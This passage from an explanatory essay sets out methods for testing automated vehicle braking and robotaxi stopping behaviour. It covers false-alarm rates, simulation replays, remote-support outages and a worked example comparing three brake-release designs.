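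Drivers might find even B unbearable. If a driver passes a similar row of parked cars once a mile, B would brake needlessly about every 25 miles. Matched pairs measure how well a system distinguishes danger from its absence, but engineers also need to know how often each scene occurs on real roads.

Testers also need results at more than one sensitivity setting. For example, an old software version might catch 90 of 100 test hazards and brake needlessly once every 1,000 miles, while a new version catches 85 and brakes needlessly once every 2,000. The new version may have a better detector, or it may only be less sensitive. To find out, engineers could lower the old version's sensitivity until it also catches 85. If the old version then brakes needlessly only once every 3,000 miles, the new detector is worse.

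A full trade-off curve shows this comparison at every setting. Hiratsuka and colleagues' four settings were points on such a curve. Separate curves for empty streets and dense traffic would be more useful than a single average.

### Replaying the decision

Replaying a recorded drive in simulation with different responses can help judge an individual stop. For the US 101 crash, an analyst could start the simulation as the car joined the freeway and compare stopping beside the ramp with driving to the next exit or pulling over at the first usable shoulder. The score for each response should count harm to everyone affected, including drivers further back and patients in a delayed ambulance.

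It is useful to compare a vehicle's action with what an attentive person would have done. Waymo already compares its collision avoidance with a model of an unimpaired driver with "eyes on the conflict". It can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state, but it doesn't need that rate to replay an event. Running a similar model on the company's long or sudden stops would show which of them an attentive driver would also have made.

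A replay can mislead if the car behind only repeats its recorded movements, because it will drive straight through a simulated car that brakes earlier. The simulated drivers have to react, and the result depends on how quickly they do. An analyst should therefore repeat the replay with different reaction times, such as 1, 1.5 and 3 seconds. If the preferred action changes with the reaction time, the replay doesn't establish which action is better.

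Hindsight can also make a stop look less reasonable than it was. Braking for an empty bag did no good, but it may have been sensible if the sensors could not yet distinguish the bag from a rock. A fairer test is to replay the decision with both possibilities, weighted by how likely each was on the evidence available. Actual outcomes still matter, because many harmful stops that were each reasonable at the time would suggest that the car needs better sensors.

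In its 2024 rule, NHTSA declined to use simulation to test compliance with FMVSS 127, saying it could not yet be sure that virtual scenarios represented the real world or that the results would match those of an actual car. It also prefers to buy its test cars anonymously, and a simulation might need the manufacturer's cooperation. These are good reasons not to pass or fail a car on a replay alone, but a company or an investigator can still use one to find stops that deserve a closer look.

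### Measuring stops and cutting the link

Robotaxi companies could report how long their cars are stopped in live traffic lanes, excluding ordinary waits at lights and in queues. The total time alone would hide long stops and mass stoppages, so a useful report would also give the longest stops on fast and slow roads separately, and the largest number of cars stopped at once.

Routine driving may never show what happens when remote help fails. To test this, a company can simulate its whole fleet on a recorded day and cut every car's link to remote help at the same moment, then repeat the test on real roads with a few cars and safety drivers on board. It should also test slow responses, because in San Francisco the link worked but the queue of help requests grew.

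Suppose 100 cars on fast roads lose their link to remote support. If they all stop in their lanes and wait 30 minutes for a crew, they spend 3,000 car-minutes as obstacles in fast traffic. If each instead takes two minutes to reach an exit and park, they spend 200 car-minutes driving without remote support. That also carries some risk, but probably much less, because the cars drive themselves anyway. A test that recorded only whether every car reached a "safe stop" would not show this difference.

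The remote staff need testing as well. Hospital researchers timed nurses' responses to real alarms, and a robotaxi company could time its staff's responses to unannounced test requests during busy periods. The slowest responses would matter more than the average, since the car waiting longest may be the one blocking a fire engine.

### Testing belief revision

Official AEB tests barely examine whether a car stops braking when new evidence shows that it doesn't need to. The United Nations regulation states that emergency braking "may be aborted" once the conditions for a collision are gone, so releasing the brakes is allowed but not required. In the US tests with a crossing pedestrian, eCFR shows that a run can end as soon as the dummy leaves the car's path, although a test of whether the car releases the brakes should begin at that point.

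A test for harmful caution triggers the protective action, supplies evidence against it, and measures how long the system takes to respond to that evidence. It also needs a control run in which a real danger persists. Without one, a system that always released the brakes after half a second would score well.

In the example below, a car is travelling at 40 mph and its software reports a pedestrian 30 metres ahead. It brakes at 7 metres per second squared. The driver behind follows one second back, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then copies the car's braking. Testers compare three designs:

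- **Finish the stop.** Once the car starts emergency braking, it continues until it is stationary.
- **Release on disappearance.** The car stops braking 0.2 seconds after it loses the object.
- **Release on clear evidence.** The car stops braking only after its sensors have had a good view of empty road for 0.4 seconds.

Testers put each design through three runs. In the first, the pedestrian is real and stays in view. In the second, testers feed a false object into the software for half a second and then give the sensors a clear view of empty road. In the third, the pedestrian is real, but testers block the sensors' view for one second, starting half a second after the car begins to brake.

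The scores use invented units of harm. A needless slowdown counts as 1, a rear-end crash as 20, and hitting the pedestrian at 40 mph as 100. A slower impact counts for less, in proportion to its energy.

| Run | Finish the stop | Release on disappearance | Release on clear evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian stays in view | Stops in time, hit from behind: 20 | Stops in time, hit from behind: 20 | Stops in time, hit from behind: 20 |
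| False object, then empty road | Stops needlessly, hit from behind: 20 | Loses 11 mph: 1 | Loses 14 mph: 1 |
| Pedestrian hidden for one second | Stops in time, hit from behind: 20 | Hits pedestrian at 15 mph, hit from behind: 34 | Stops in time, hit from behind: 20 |
| Total harm | 60 | 55 | 41 |
| Time to release after the false object goes | Never | 0.2 s | 0.4 s |

The driver behind is too close to avoid a car that stops completely, so even the correct stops score 20. Stopping is still right in those runs, because hitting the pedestrian at full speed would do far more harm. In the false-object run, finishing the stop causes a rear-end crash at a closing speed of about 23 mph. The other two designs avoid this crash.

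A test that measured only how quickly a vehicle revises its decision to brake would favour vehicles that release the brakes as soon as they stop detecting an obstacle. That vehicle design fails because an obstacle can still be in the road when something blocks the sensors' view of it.

The fault would be very hard to detect in fleet statistics from ordinary driving, but the control run makes it obvious. If false objects were 1,000 times as common as hidden pedestrians, releasing on disappearance would do 1,034 units of harm for every 1,020 done by releasing on clear evidence, a difference of about 1%. The weights also matter, because a slower release leaves the driver behind less room, and the scores above ignore this unless there is a crash.

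A serious version of the test would vary the speed, the following distance and the type of contrary evidence. It would also need many repetitions, since the failure rate could still be 10% after 30 control runs without a failure. Some runs should start with a harmless-looking object that turns out to be dangerous, because a car may be just as slow to correct itself when it has wrongly classified the road as clear.

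The same method works for stops that last minutes. Testers could put a robotaxi behind a school bus with flashing lights, then park a van so that it hides the bus. The car should stay stopped. They could then move the van, switch off the lights, fold away the stop arm and time how long the car takes to set off. The second half of the test is needed because a car that never moved would pass the first half but still block the road.
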